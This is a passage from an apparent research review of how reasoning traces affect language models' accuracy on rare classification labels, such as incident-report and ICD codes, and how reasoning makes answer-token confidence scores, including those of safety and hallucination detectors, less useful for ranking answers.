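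None of these steps depends on how many past reports had the label, so the benefit could be largest for rare labels. The trace can also introduce mistakes. For example, if it includes a hot pump that isn't in the report, "overheating" becomes the better match.

*Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for the comparison step. The researchers used hospital notes and ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, whose US version has more than 70,000 codes. They gave a model the correct codes for a note mixed with wrong codes that had similar descriptions. In one condition the model wrote a trace first, and in the other it had to start with a code. The model was almost perfect in both conditions when there were no wrong codes. As the researchers added wrong codes, performance fell in both conditions, but it fell more slowly with the trace,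 and the gap widened.

We would expect this result if a trace helps the model tell similar definitions apart. However, the researchers did not break the result down by how rare the codes were. They also restricted the direct answers to a fixed format, which may account for part of the difference.

### How much comes from prompting and how much from reasoning?

In MADE, extreme-tail F1 is about 0.12 for a typical fine-tuned model, 0.24 for Qwen3-235B Instruct and 0.33 for Qwen3-235B Thinking. The successive gains of 0.12 and 0.09 are not necessarily due to prompting and reasoning, respectively.

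The first of those figures can't support that conclusion, because the two models differ in almost everything. The fine-tuned models have between 150 million and 70 billion parameters, compared with Qwen3's 235 billion, and their developers trained them on different text. If one of the ten example reports in the prompt has the rare label, the prompted model may also copy it without using the definition. Agarwal and colleagues report no run that leaves out either the definitions or the examples.

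Their results for Llama-3.1 allow a closer comparison, because they fine-tuned the base models and prompted the instruct versions at two sizes.

| Extreme-tail F1 | Generative fine-tuning | Prompted instruct version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Prompting does worse than fine-tuning here. The smaller Qwen3 instruct models also fall short of 0.12, scoring 0.05 at 30B and 0.09 at 4B. Of the seven instruct models, only Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1 score above 0.12. A definition in the prompt seems to help only models that are strong enough to use it.

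The evidence for an effect of reasoning is stronger. In the three Qwen3 pairs, the thinking version scores 0.09, 0.23 and 0.11 higher on extreme-tail labels, with the same prompt and examples. The greater room for improvement at low scores doesn't fully explain these gains. In the 235B pair, thinking closes about 12% of the distance to a perfect score on extreme-tail labels and 5% on head labels, and the smaller pairs show the same pattern. The thinking versions' extra training could still explain some of the gain. A cleaner experiment would run one model with reasoning switched on and off, with and without the definitions and the examples.

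### Do reasoning models simply propose more labels?

Another possible explanation is that reasoning models just assign rare labels more often, without recognising them any better. This would raise recall and lower precision, but F1 could still go up. Suppose ten reports have a rare label. One model assigns it to three reports, two of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.31. Another assigns it to 20 reports, six of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.40. The second model finds three times as many true cases, but its precision is 30% instead of 67%.

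The Jaccard score hardly differs within the 235B pair, but that doesn't rule this out. If a report has nine true labels and a model proposes nine, six of them correct, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. If the model then adds three more labels and only one is correct, the score is 7/14, which is still 0.5. The thinking version could therefore be adding labels that are wrong two times out of three without changing its Jaccard score. The prompt tells both versions to assign a label only if they are sure, but they may not apply the same standard.

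Agarwal and colleagues published only F1 scores. Testing whether the thinking version recognises rare labels better or simply proposes more of them would require precision and recall for each frequency band, along with the number of labels each model assigns. If the thinking version had both higher precision and higher recall on extreme-tail labels, proposing more labels would not explain its advantage. If only its recall were higher, the next step would be to prompt the instruct version to propose as many rare labels as the thinking version, and then compare how many were correct.

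Medical coding offers indirect evidence against the rival explanation. Motzfeldt and colleagues' coding system, *Code Like Humans*, follows the steps of a human coder. It extracts evidence from the note, looks up terms in the official alphabetical index, checks the candidates against the hierarchy and the coding guidelines, and reconciles the list. They ran it with reasoning models. With Qwen3-235B, recall fell from 0.62 after the first step to 0.47 after the last, while precision rose from 0.06 to 0.40. Macro F1 rose from 0.09 to 0.28 because the system discarded wrong codes.

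In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Eng, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported precision and recall for rare codes, those with at most 100 training examples. They tested models on 150 hospital discharge summaries containing 233 instances of these codes. Each model coded the summaries once from memory and once with tools for searching the index, reading a code's full entry and consulting the guidelines. The number of codes each model proposed can be calculated from its precision and recall.

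| Model (rare codes only) | Precision, memory → tools | Recall, memory → tools | Codes proposed, memory → tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.13 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.40 | about 590 → 290 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.27 → 0.36 | about 580 → 365 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.21 → 0.39 | about 485 → 365 |

With the tools, every model proposed fewer rare codes and got more of them right. Part of the drop may come from the tools rejecting codes that don't exist. These results support looking up definitions and checking candidates, but they are not evidence that a reasoning trace itself helps, because Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus ran with reasoning switched off and only GLM-5 Turbo had it on.

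### Rare diagnosis codes and rare diseases

Complete coding systems show the same contrast between rare and common codes as MADE. Both medical studies used PLM-ICD, a small fine-tuned classifier, as the baseline. Motzfeldt and colleagues' system had a higher macro F1 than PLM-ICD (0.28 against 0.25) but a lower micro F1 (0.43 against 0.48), which is consistent with it being better on rare codes and worse on common ones.

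The same study also tested a 70B reasoning model, a Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, with and without the four-step procedure. Its macro F1 was 0.18 when it coded the notes directly from a list of about 1,000 codes and 0.24 when it worked through the four steps. The model could reason in both conditions, so the gain came from looking things up and dividing the task.

Eng and colleagues ran this procedure with newer models. Their scores are F1 over all instances of the codes in each band.

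| System | Rare codes | Common codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PLM-ICD, fine-tuned | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Four-step procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Four-step procedure, GPT-5.2 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Free use of tools, Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Free use of tools, GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Opus 4.6 with reasoning off did about as well on rare codes as GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, and both beat the fine-tuned classifier. This shows that a model can do well on rare codes without a built-in reasoning mode if it can look up definitions and work in several steps. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of reasoning, because the two models are different.

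The four-step procedure also failed on injuries and their external causes, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.01 on rare codes with the procedure and 0.28 with free use of the tools. Eng and colleagues attribute this to the procedure's fixed search, which could not bring up the companion codes that the guidelines require, such as the code for where an accident happened. Even with free use of the tools, between 66% and 86% of the missed codes, depending on the type, had never come up in a search. Comparing definitions does not help a model find the right code if the search has not returned that code. MADE avoids this problem by putting every definition in the prompt.

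*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested reasoning directly, with less favourable results. It used Qwen3's thinking mode on German tumour diagnoses. Thinking did not improve the share of exactly correct codes, and it made responses more than 100 times slower. It sometimes moved the answer into the right broad category but did not reliably find the exact subcategory. In the pump example, this would be like getting down the hierarchy but failing to tell the closest definitions apart.

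The evidence that reasoning helps models diagnose rare diseases is thin because the studies compare different models, not the same model with reasoning on and off. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) found that reasoning models generally beat general-purpose ones at diagnosing rare diseases. The best model without specialised training was OpenAI's o1, with an accuracy of 0.487. In *RareLens* (2026), which used 8,567 cases, GPT-5 was the strongest of 11 general models. It put the right disease first in 57.1% of cases at the first visit, compared with 65.5% for a specialised system. GPT-5 and o1 are reasoning models, but they also differ from their competitors in size and training data.

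### Recalling little-known facts

Coding the pump report requires knowing that arcing leaves pits in metal. If the label's definition doesn't mention this, the model must recall it from training. Two studies from Google Research and the Technion tested whether reasoning helps with this kind of recall by comparing the same models with reasoning switched on and off.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It distinguished facts a model has stored from facts it can produce when asked. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, for example by finishing the Wikipedia passage it came from. For a fact to count as known, the model also had to answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions ("Who played at this club?" and "Where did this band play?").

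Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

Rare facts gained more from thinking in total because the model had failed to recall more of them in the first place. Each missing rare fact was less likely to be recovered than a missing popular one, with thinking recovering about 55% of the rare facts and about 73% of the popular ones.

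Thinking was much less useful when the model had not stored the fact. Across the models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of those they had not stored. For incident reports, this suggests that a reasoning trace can help a model recall background knowledge about a device that it would otherwise miss, but can't supply a definition the model has never read.

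Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with simple questions that need no chain of deduction. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. With its own traces, the model reached 27.9% and 56.9%. Most of the gain in single answers therefore came from the extra computation involved in generating more tokens, regardless of their content. The content mattered more when a question counted as correct if any of up to 100 attempts was right.

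They also extracted the related facts from the real traces, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain over repeated attempts. In one case, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal only after listing the earlier ones.

A trace that lists evidence and compares definitions may therefore help in two ways, and a reader can't tell from the text how much each contributed. The same study found that false facts in a trace may also reduce accuracy. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the trace was correct, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this gap exists because harder questions produce more false facts, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. A trace that wrongly states that the pump was hot could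 similarly make a correct label less likely.

### Where reasoning adds little

Reasoning is much less useful on ordinary classification tasks. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with six reasoning strategies on news topics, question types, sentiment, irony and sarcasm. Simple step-by-step reasoning typically added 1 to 3 points on large models. Many of the strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

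More elaborate reasoning methods often made results worse. "Tree of thought", in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the one that scores best, lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's macro F1 on news topics from 81.5 to 65.4 out of 100. A single long chain of reasoning raised it instead, to 86.3. Gemini-2.5-Flash did best on the same task with no reasoning.

These tasks have two to six classes and no long tail, so they can't show whether reasoning helps with rare labels. A model choosing between sport and business has few similar definitions to compare, and Motzfeldt and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit from a reasoning trace when there were no wrong codes to reject. But the number of classes isn't the only thing that matters, since long reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's macro F1 on sarcasm, a two-class task, from 53.7 to 64.0.

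Reasoning models also do worse than fine-tuned models on common labels. On MADE's head labels, their macro F1 is between 0.53 and 0.68, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the fine-tuned models. A likely reason is that definitions don't describe the habits of the people who assign the codes. If two codes could both describe a loose cable and the FDA's coders nearly always choose one of them, a classifier will learn that preference from thousands of examples, but a reasoning model can't infer it from the definitions. Motzfeldt and colleagues similarly attribute PLM-ICD's advantage on common codes to its training data, which came from the same hospital as the test notes.

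Eng and colleagues added a fine-tuned classifier, PLM-ICD, to the language models' tools so that the models could check the codes it suggested. This improved GPT-5.2's results on rare codes but worsened those of Opus 4.6. Opus had been finding 59% of the rare codes by searching the index about 35 times per note, and it searched 31% less when it had a list of suggestions to check.

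## Why answer probabilities lose their meaning after a reasoning trace

The reasoning trace that helps a model find a rare label also changes what its token probabilities measure. An instruct model writes the label straight after the report, so the label's probability reflects how strongly the model connects the two. A reasoning model writes the label after a trace that has usually named it already. The label's probability then mostly reflects whether the label follows from the trace, and it can be close to 1 even if the trace's reasoning is wrong.

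### One trace out of many

If its decoding includes some randomness, a reasoning model can write many different traces for the same report x. Its overall probability for an answer a is an average over all of them:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Here P(r | x) is the probability that the model writes trace r, and P(a | x, r) is the probability of answer a given that trace. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes step-by-step prompting in these terms and notes that the number of possible traces makes the full sum hard to compute. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) applies the same view to reasoning models. A single run contains only one trace, so it can't show how probable the answer would be given the others.

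Take the infusion pump with the pitted contact again. Suppose the model can write five equally likely traces. Four conclude that the label is "electrical arcing" (A) and one concludes that it is "short circuit" (B). After each trace, the model gives 0.99 to the label that the trace chose and 0.01 to the other one. The average for A is:

$$P(A \mid x) = \tfrac{4}{5}(0.99) + \tfrac{1}{5}(0.01) \approx 0.79$$

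An office that runs the model once gets a score of 0.99, not 0.79. That score is for arcing in four runs out of five and for short circuit in the other. No threshold can separate the two answers, because they have the same score.

Running the model several times helps only if the uncertainty score compares the answers. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, one of the scores that Welch and colleagues tested, averages the negative logarithm of each answer's probability over the runs, without checking whether the answers match. In the pump example the result is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. It would still be 0.01 if all five traces had ended in arcing, whereas agreement across samples would rise from 0.8 to 1.

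Even the 0.79 measures only how the model's answers are distributed, not the chance that arcing is correct, because most of the traces may share one mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured agreement for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Agreement had an ECE of 0.30, meaning it differed from actual accuracy by 30 percentage points on average.

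A probability read after a reasoning trace can be meaningful in principle. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether the particular answer is right given the reasoning behind it. If the trace contains real evidence, such as a calculation that checks out, the probability should go up. The score of 0.99 would be useful if it appeared mostly after sound traces, and experiments are needed to check whether it does.

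### Reasoning about pictures

The most detailed experiments come from Welch and colleagues, who worked with vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text. They used four datasets:

- Oxford-IIIT Pet asks for the breed of a cat or dog.
- OK-VQA asks open questions about a picture that require outside knowledge.
- MathVista poses mathematical problems with diagrams and charts.
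- MMMU-Pro-Vision has expert-level multiple-choice questions.

The pet dataset is the only pure classification task. Welch and colleagues included it as a control, since reasoning shouldn't help much with recognising a breed.

The main results are for Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model. Each cell below gives figures for the instruct version answering directly, the instruct version prompted to reason, and the thinking version, in that order. Agreement is measured over ten runs. In the self-check, the model responds yes or no to its own answer.

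| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | PRR, token entropy | PRR, self-check | PRR, agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3 / 76.2 / 77.2 | 0.735 / 0.205 / 0.086 | 0.709 / 0.314 / 0.538 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9 / 52.1 / 56.0 | 0.510 / 0.174 / 0.065 | 0.465 / 0.441 / 0.190 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1 / 46.0 / 56.6 | 0.479 / 0.376 / 0.403 | 0.380 / 0.409 / 0.112 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
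| MathVista | 63.6 / 70.4 / 80.3 | 0.413 / 0.171 / −0.056 | 0.473 / 0.557 / 0.291 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |

The contrast between accuracy and PRR is sharpest on MathVista. From the instruct to the thinking version, accuracy rises from 63.6% to 80.3% while the PRR of token entropy falls from 0.413 to −0.056, so wrong answers come with slightly more confidence than right ones. PRR also falls on OK-VQA, from 0.510 to 0.065, even though the two versions are equally accurate.

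The drop in token entropy's PRR from the first figure to the second shows that prompting alone can cause much of the damage. Welch and colleagues repeated this comparison with Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemma3-4B and InternVL3-9B. Across all four models, four datasets and five scores based on answer tokens, PRR fell in all 80 cases, by between 0.04 and 0.67. The drop can be large even when accuracy hardly changes. On MathVista, InternVL3-9B's accuracy went from 63.7% to 62.6%, while the PRR of its answer probability fell from 0.747 to 0.153.

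On three of the four datasets, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B has an even lower token-entropy PRR than the prompted instruct version. Longer traces could explain this on MathVista, where the thinking version writes about 1,370 tokens on average and the prompted version about 170. But on the pet pictures the thinking version's traces are shorter, at about 130 tokens against 160, so length can't explain its lower PRR there. Its additional training may therefore add to the problem.

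Prompted reasoning weakened the self-check less, and on MathVista it improved it. But on all four datasets, the self-check worked worse for the thinking version than for the instruct version, which answers directly.

A more accurate model might be the better purchase even if its confidence scores rank its answers poorly. Welch and colleagues also report a measure that takes accuracy into account, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It is the share of inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. With token entropy as the score, reasoning training lowered AUGRC on MathVista from 0.146 to 0.108. Ranking answers at random would give half the error rate, or about 0.099 for the thinking version. Token entropy therefore ranked that version's answers slightly worse than chance, and the improvement came entirely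 from the model making fewer errors. On the pet pictures, where accuracy didn't rise, AUGRC more than doubled, from 0.053 to 0.112.

### Confidence close to 1 on almost everything

In the same study, the ECE of the thinking version's answer probability is very close to the model's error rate on three datasets. A model that reported a confidence of 1 for every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so this suggests that the thinking version gives nearly all its answers on these datasets a probability close to 1.

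| Dataset | Error rate | ECE of answer probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| MathVista | 0.197 | 0.189 |

The instruct version has an ECE of 0.214 on MathVista, so the thinking version is slightly better calibrated by this measure, even though its ranking has collapsed. A model that is nearly certain of its answers is less overconfident if it is right 80% of the time than if it is right 64%. Reasoning worsened the calibration of the answer probability in 13 of the 16 prompted comparisons, where accuracy changed less.

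Welch and colleagues also sorted questions into four groups by whether the answer was right or wrong before and after reasoning. The scores based on answer tokens tended to rise in all four groups, including the one where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. Agreement and the self-check showed no such general rise.

### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues call their explanation implicit answer conditioning. As a trace moves towards a conclusion, it makes that conclusion the predictable continuation of the text. A high probability on the final answer therefore mostly shows that the answer is consistent with the trace.

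They tracked this process on MathVista by cutting traces off at successive points, adding the marker that opens the answer, and measuring the probability of the model's final answer. This probability rose as more of the trace was included, at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise when text classifiers raised false alarms.

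The ranking of answers can change only if some probabilities rise more than others, and these averages don't show how much the rise varies between answers. If the rise depends on how plainly a trace states its conclusion, an answer that started at 0.5 can overtake one that started at 0.7, whether or not it is correct. Once most scores lie between 0.98 and 1, tiny differences that have little to do with correctness can decide the order.

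Among the instruct models prompted to reason, longer traces were associated with lower confidence, even after Welch and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was right. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that writing more raises a model's confidence. Long traces probably indicate difficult questions.

The number of times a trace mentions the final answer is a better predictor of answer probability. On OK-VQA, more mentions went with higher answer probability, even among wrong answers. Agreement and the self-check were almost unrelated to the number of mentions. Causation could run in the opposite direction, since a model that assigns its answer a high probability from the start may mention it more often.

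### Hiding the answer in the trace

Welch and colleagues altered the traces to separate these possibilities. They took the 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct's trace contained its final answer, and replaced every exact mention of that answer with a placeholder. They then recomputed the probability of the same answer after the altered trace. Because the answers stay fixed, accuracy can't change. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

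| PRR on OK-VQA | Answer probability | Perplexity | Token entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.469 | 0.481 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| Random tokens hidden | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.137 |
| Answer mentions hidden | 0.475 | 0.436 | 0.329 |

Hiding the answer in the reasoning trace raised the PRR of the answer probability from 0.141 to 0.475, closing 94% of the gap to the run without reasoning. Random masking raised it only to 0.210. Since the model, picture and answer were the same, the visible mentions of the answer must have caused much of the loss. With those mentions hidden, the probability again depended on how well the answer fitted the picture and the remaining text.

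Hiding the answer helped much less on MathVista, where it raised the PRR of the answer probability from 0.115 to 0.200, about a fifth of the way to the 0.522 without reasoning. Random masking lowered it to −0.032. Welch and colleagues suspect that masking breaks the working in a mathematical trace. A trace can also give the answer away without stating it, as when it ends with "twelve minus nine". The masking results therefore support the explanation strongly for short factual answers but less strongly for long derivations.

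Welch and colleagues tested an extreme, artificial case of this effect. They had the instruct model reason about 200 MathVista problems and answer, then do so again several times with all the earlier text still in view. From the second round on, the probability of the answer was close to 1. The model was not becoming more accurate, so they attribute the high probability to the model repeating itself.

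Answer probabilities can lose their meaning even when the model settles on an answer late in the trace, because they are computed from the final answer's tokens, after the model has settled. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave to multiple-choice questions after reasoning. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option led from the middle of the trace or earlier until the end, so in the other two-thirds the model settled later. In arithmetic, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the trace.

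### Results that don't fit the pattern

Some likelihood scores improved on MMMU-Pro-Vision. For the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B, the PRR of Monte Carlo sequence entropy rose from 0.447 to 0.556, above the 0.455 for agreement. The three scores from a single run fell by less than 0.1. The model's answer probabilities were close to 1 on this dataset too, so the small differences that remained must have contained useful information.

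One likely reason is that the questions are hard. If some traces end without a firm conclusion, the final token still reflects the doubt, and an average over ten runs reflects how often this happens. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) offers some support. It tested the same thinking model on easy questions about whether an object appears in a picture, and on harder ones about illusions, edited images and charts. Among the model's "yes" answers, token entropy separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.492 on the easy questions and 0.662 on the hard ones.

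Singal also found that the effect varies between models. On the easy questions, the instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B had an AUROC of 0.899, while the thinking version scored 0.492, no better than chance. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which also wrote a trace for nearly every question, scored 0.716. Singal concludes that the collapse depends on how developers train a model. The comparison is incomplete because he tested no instruct version of GLM, which might have scored higher. The figures are also based on few wrong "yes" answers: 51 from the Qwen instruct model, 34 from the thinking one and 35 from GLM.

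Agreement across samples has its own exception, the pet-breed dataset, which matters more for incident coding. On the three question-answering datasets, reasoning raised the PRR of agreement in all 15 comparisons that Welch and colleagues ran, which covered four models prompted to reason and the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B. On pet breeds it lowered PRR in all five comparisons, with the largest fall, from 0.525 to 0.223, in the thinking version. Welch and colleagues still describe agreement as reliable across all their datasets. It remained among the better scores on pet breeds after reasoning, but only because the scores based on answer tokens had fallen further.

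The fall is clearer by some measures than by others. On the pet pictures, Spearman's correlation between agreement and correctness fell in three of the five comparisons and rose in two. The calibration of agreement improved on every dataset, including this one.

Welch and colleagues don't explain why the pet pictures behave differently. The lack of accuracy gains can't fully explain it, because prompting also lowered accuracy on OK-VQA, where agreement still improved. Breed errors may come from misreading the picture. If the model sees a tabby pattern as spots, every trace starts from the same mistake and reaches the same wrong breed. A mathematical error is more likely to be a slip that occurs in one trace but not the next. Nobody has tested this idea on these data.

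### Evidence from text

The effect also occurs without pictures. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven instruct models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are now at least two years old. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

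Across all questions, calibration error (ECE) rose in five models and fell in two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which may have gained enough accuracy to justify some of the extra confidence. Fu and colleagues then looked only at questions where a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy on these questions was identical, but ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o. Their results establish overconfidence in text and a smaller gap between right and wrong answers, but not a fall in PRR, because they didn't report a ranking measure.

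*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) covers newer models. In four models that answered without reasoning, the probability of the chosen option separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, and generally did better than the models' stated confidence. In Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B, which answered with reasoning, option probability did better than stated confidence in only three of seven comparisons. Whether the answer was right explained a median of 0.6% of the variation in option probability. Kumaran interprets this to mean that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread along the trace, and that the answer token reflects only a small part of it. The two groups of models faced partly different questions, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of closely related models with and without reasoning.

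### From one answer to a list of codes

In MADE, unlike in all these tests, the answer is a list of about nine codes. Implicit answer conditioning could still explain why all five formulas that Agarwal and colleagues tried gave reasoning models about the same low PRR. Each formula summarises token probabilities that the model computes after the trace. If the trace has already determined which codes the model will write, no formula can recover the earlier uncertainty from those probabilities.

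The length of the answer could weaken or strengthen the effect. The model might settle on arcing in the trace but barely discuss the health effect, so some uncertainty remains when it writes the list. A score for the whole report then mixes codes that were settled in the trace with codes that were not. On the other hand, a trace can also remove doubts by leaving a code out. If the model considers "fire" for half a page and then drops it, the final list contains no token for fire, and the score doesn't show how close the decision was. An instruct model can leave codes out too, but when it finds two codes about equally likely, the probabilities at the token where they differ will show it.

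The code hierarchy adds some predictable tokens, since a specific code implies its broader codes. This makes the scores less informative for both versions of Qwen3, so it can't explain the gap between them.

The averaging formula also works for one label at a time. The model's overall probability for a label is the probability that the list contains it, averaged over possible traces. In the pump example, this gives about 0.79 for arcing and 0.21 for short circuit, though any single list would show one of them at 0.99 and omit the other. Estimating these averages takes repeated runs, which Agarwal and colleagues did not collect for any reasoning model. Given the pet pictures, we can't assume that repeated runs would restore the ranking in a classification task. Incident reports might behave differently, since the evidence is already in words and traces may differ in how they apply a definition.

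The masking test would show more directly whether the explanation holds for MADE. Researchers could take the traces of Qwen3-235B Thinking, hide every code and label name that also appears in the final list, and recompute the probabilities of that list. If hiding the labels raised the PRR from 0.34 most of the way to the instruct version's 0.56, and hiding random tokens did not, implicit answer conditioning would account for most of the difference. A smaller change would be harder to interpret, as it was on MathVista. A trace can describe current jumping across a gap without using the word "arcing", and masking would leave that description in place.

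## Confident errors when false alarms must be rare

Scores close to 1 on both right and wrong answers do the most damage when a category is rare. Suppose an office runs a battery-fire detector over 10,000 incident reports, 100 of which describe a fire. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 reports (a false-positive rate of 1%), it raises 99 false alarms, almost one for every real fire. If it finds 40% of the fires, 40 of its 139 alerts are real, a precision of about 29%. If it finds only 13.8% of them, precision drops to about 12%.

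In general, if a share π of cases is positive, recall is R and the false-positive rate is F, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

For half the alerts to be right at 40% recall, the false-positive rate in this example would have to be about 0.4%. The limit is far stricter for an extreme-tail label in MADE. If one report in 10,000 has the label, about one alert in 250 would be correct at 40% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

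The recall figures used to illustrate the arithmetic come from Chegini and colleagues. One model that screened texts for safety had a recall of 40% without a reasoning trace and 13.8% with one.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

In work first released in October 2025, Chegini and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on two yes-or-no tasks. The first, safety detection, is to judge whether a user's prompt or a model's reply is unsafe. The second, hallucination detection, is to judge whether an answer goes beyond or contradicts the passage it should be based on. Five of the models were ordinary language models that reasoned only when prompted to. Three were reasoning models, whose reasoning the researchers switched off by inserting an empty trace. The other three were fine-tuned for one of the tasks.

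The score is a form of answer-token confidence. The researchers add the opening of the answer field, either straight after the prompt or after the finished reasoning trace, and read the probabilities of the two possible labels, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe". They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and use the probability of "Unsafe" as the score. They compute accuracy with a threshold of 0.5. For recall at a 1% false-positive rate, they raise the threshold until at most 1% of the safe texts score above it.

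The table gives averages weighted by test set size, first with reasoning off and then with it on. AUROC here is the chance that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random safe one, or that a random unfaithful answer scores higher than a random faithful one. It does not measure how often right answers score higher than wrong ones.

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives (%) | Recall at 5% (%) |
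| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B fine-tuned, safety | 76.9 → 80.6 | 0.884 → 0.855 | 40.0 → 13.8 | 62.6 → 46.0 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4 → 80.6 | 0.872 → 0.858 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 59.1 → 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled), safety | 81.9 → 80.2 | 0.894 → 0.880 | 39.9 → 22.3 | 63.4 → 54.9 |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9 → 83.0 | 0.843 → 0.876 | 46.5 → 35.4 | 59.0 → 60.5 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4 → 85.8 | 0.889 → 0.921 | 51.8 → 39.2 | 65.6 → 69.1 |
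| K2-Think, hallucination | 83.1 → 85.7 | 0.903 → 0.934 | 54.4 → 53.3 | 69.6 → 68.2 |

Eight models did both tasks and three did one, which makes 19 comparisons. Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of them. It lowered average recall at 1% false positives in all 19, though sometimes only slightly.

In the hallucination rows, AUROC rises while recall at the strict limit falls. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, and rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the curve's width. Even if recall in that range fell from 50% to zero, AUROC would drop by only 0.005. A buyer who compares detectors by AUROC could therefore choose the one that works worse at the threshold the office will use.

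On safety, reasoning lowered recall at the strict limit more in models trained to reason. Recall fell by 18 to 26 percentage points in the three reasoning models and the fine-tuned one, and by 2 to 18 points in the ordinary models. In the original Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 31.8% to 29.5%. Fine-tuning that model on reasoning traces raised its recall without reasoning to 40.0% and lowered its recall with reasoning to 13.8%, so most of the gap between the two modes appeared with the fine-tuning.

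### How a model can make fewer false alarms and still lose recall

With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned safety model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. With reasoning off, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the wrong ones tended to be less extreme.

To see where the extreme scores came from, Chegini and colleagues cut each trace off after every token and measured the probability of the "unsafe" label. For one harmless prompt, Llama-3-8B's probability rose from 9% to 99% over the trace. Averaged over false alarms, the probability also rose steadily towards certainty in several other models and in both tasks. Some rise is expected because a case counts as a false alarm only if its final probability exceeds 50%, but this selection doesn't explain why the probability rose to near certainty.

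Extreme scores reduce recall at a fixed false-positive rate only if the order changes too, with false alarms moving up among the correct detections.

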